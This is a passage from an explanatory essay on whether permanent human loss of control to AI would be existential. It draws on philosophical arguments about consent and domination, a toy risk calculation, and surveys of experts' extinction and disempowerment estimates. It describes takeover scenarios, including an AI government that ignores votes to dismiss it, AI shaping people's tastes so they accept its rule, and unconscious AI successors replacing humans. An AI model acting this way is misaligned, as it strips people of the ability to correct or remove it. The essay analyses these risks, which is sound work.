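People who hold any of the four views can agree that this outcome would be existential, though they disagree about how likely it is. The exception is anyone who thinks that humans' successors could preserve the prospects that matter for humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential because they assume it would also end those prospects, and they accept that someone who thinks otherwise would have to classify it differently.

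### Prosperous but powerless

The hardest case to classify is one in which people live well but have no control over society's major decisions. They choose their own work, friends and holidays, while AI systems make the laws, direct research and decide what happens beyond Earth, and nobody can change this arrangement.

Someone who cares only about welfare can deny that losing control to AGI would be a catastrophe. Very few people have ever noticeably influenced the direction of civilisation, and a person with one vote among billions would hardly miss it. Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University told Pew Research Center that many people throughout history have been happy to leave important decisions to a god, a monarch or experts. He expected people to let AI run public policy once it was no more biased than human policymakers. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours accepts in its profile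 *Gradual Disempowerment* that some versions of this future could look like a utopia. If people lived longer and happier lives than any human government could have given them, it would be odd to say that humanity's potential for good lives had been destroyed.

The opposing view is that governing ourselves is valuable even when somebody else would do it better. Krook's happy slave is one argument for this. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, gives another. Pettit argues that one person can dominate another by having the power to interfere in her life without regard for her interests, even if he never uses it. On this view, an AI ruler would wrong people by holding that power over them, however well it treated them.

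Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach to help show when power over others is acceptable. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does not disempower the players, because they consent to this and benefit from it. They can also leave the team. If humanity had once consented to AI rule but could no longer withdraw its consent, it would be in a much weaker position than the players.

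People's satisfaction would not prove that they still consented, either. Bales notes that influencing what people want is a form of power. An AI that shaped people's tastes from childhood could make them content with almost any arrangement.

### Why welfare might depend on power

A person who places no value on self-government still has a reason to want it, because even good rulers may go wrong. Suppose a benevolent AI government has a 1% chance each century of changing into one that treats people terribly. If nobody can correct it, the chance that this has happened after *n* centuries is

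1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% after 1,000 years and 63% after 10,000. If people could correct nine in ten such failures in time, the chance of a lasting failure would fall to about 1% after 1,000 years and 10% after 10,000.

Human governments make disastrous mistakes too. If they had a 2% chance each century of causing a catastrophe nobody could recover from, such as an extreme nuclear war, people would be safer under the AI even if they could not correct it. They might be safest if the AI governed and they could dismiss it, although they might also dismiss a good AI by mistake. These numbers are invented, but someone who cares only about welfare has to compare how often people and AI would fail, and how often anyone could repair the damage.

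Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment fits this reasoning well. It requires both that humanity has lost meaningful influence and that it permanently lacks any realistic way to restore it. Two countries might each let AI make every public decision, with nobody objecting for fifty years. In one, voters could dismiss the AI next month and run things themselves, while in the other the AI would ignore the vote. Daily life might be identical, but only the second country meets both conditions, and only if the obstacle is permanent. Drills like those in the previous section are one way to find out whether people could still take back control.

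Applying the definition requires value judgements. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling lost influence existential involves judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Permanent powerlessness destroys an important part of humanity's potential if that potential includes choosing its own future. But if potential means only the good lives that people could have, a prosperous and reliably benevolent AI government might fulfil it.

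### Could good successors make up for the loss?

Some people would accept a future without human control, or even without humans, if our successors lived well. 80,000 Hours suggests that humanity might one day decide to leave the future to AI systems it considers "worthy descendants". Bostrom's and Ord's definitions allow for this, since neither is limited to our species.

Humanity choosing to hand over control is very different from losing it by accident. The *Gradual Disempowerment* profile warns that AI systems with no conscious experiences might replace people, or that fierce competition between digital agents might dominate the future. Either could leave a busy, technologically advanced civilisation that contains little anyone would value.

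Nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an AI system is conscious. Permanently handing the future to AI successors would therefore risk everything on an unanswered question that people might answer correctly if they waited. Even if the successors were conscious and happy, that would not excuse mistreating the people alive during the change.

It also matters who loses control. Bales contrasts a cruel dictator who loses power to AI with a democracy that does. The dictator's subjects might be better off, at least if the AI treated them well, so we shouldn't count every transfer of power from humans to AI as a loss.

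### What experts expect

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI systems would by 2035 be "designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The result does not represent experts in general, because Pew Research Center invited more than 10,000 people and let them choose whether to take part. The question also concerned how companies design products, and a product that is hard to control need not cause any permanent loss.

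Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 386 experts for *Human Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026), and 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and key functions of society within ten years. This is a forecast about use, and people can use AI more while keeping control of it.

A survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers a question much closer to the one here, which was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for that wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a later round, answered in December 2024.

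Other forecasts cover harms that are easier to define. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers mass deaths and the decline of democracies, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes harm from concentrated power. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives his estimate of the risk of extinction.

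| What the question asked about | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same outcome | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| An AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
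| At least two of eight large democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040 | The same experts | About 25% if AI progress is rapid |
| Catastrophic harm from AI-driven power centralisation by 2030 | Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | Mean 18%, or 11% with practical safeguards |
| Human extinction from AI within ten years | Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% |

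These people may disagree even though their percentages are similar, because their estimates cover different outcomes. The AI researchers' question combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who answers 10% might be thinking of lethal viruses or a comfortable life under AI rule. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" harm can mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output, and damage to institutions could be temporary. For example, two democracies could become authoritarian in 2035 and recover by 2050.

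In the same study, over-reliance ranked eighth among the 24 risks when experts chose the ones that worried them most, but twentieth by expected severity. The severity ratings covered only the five years to 2030, so they would leave out most of the harm from a slow loss of skills or influence.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate of their own, but they explain what an estimate would have to include. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once it has happened, then

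P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C).

Suppose C has a 10% chance and Q is 95%. The first part then adds only 0.5 percentage points. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any such catastrophe, the total is 3.5%. Most of that total comes from the second part, which a question about mass deaths would not cover. None of the surveys in the table included a separate question about the second part.

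The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a slightly reworded version of the AI researchers' question was 50.5%, probably in part because people worried about AI were more likely to attend. The researchers' survey has a milder form of this problem. Portfolio reports that only about 10% of those invited replied in the latest round, and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. Their agreement with the latest human median is only weak support for that figure, because models learn from text in which people discuss such estimates.

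Paul Christiano has also become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He is warning about loss of control, which could happen without human extinction.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to predictions of extinction because a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. Claims of permanent disempowerment are especially hard to test, since no number of years without recovery proves that recovery is impossible. Forecasters could make their claims easier to check by predicting earlier steps, such as whether a hospital will pass an 18-day drill without AI in 2030, or whether any country will have taken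 back a major public decision from an AI system by 2035.
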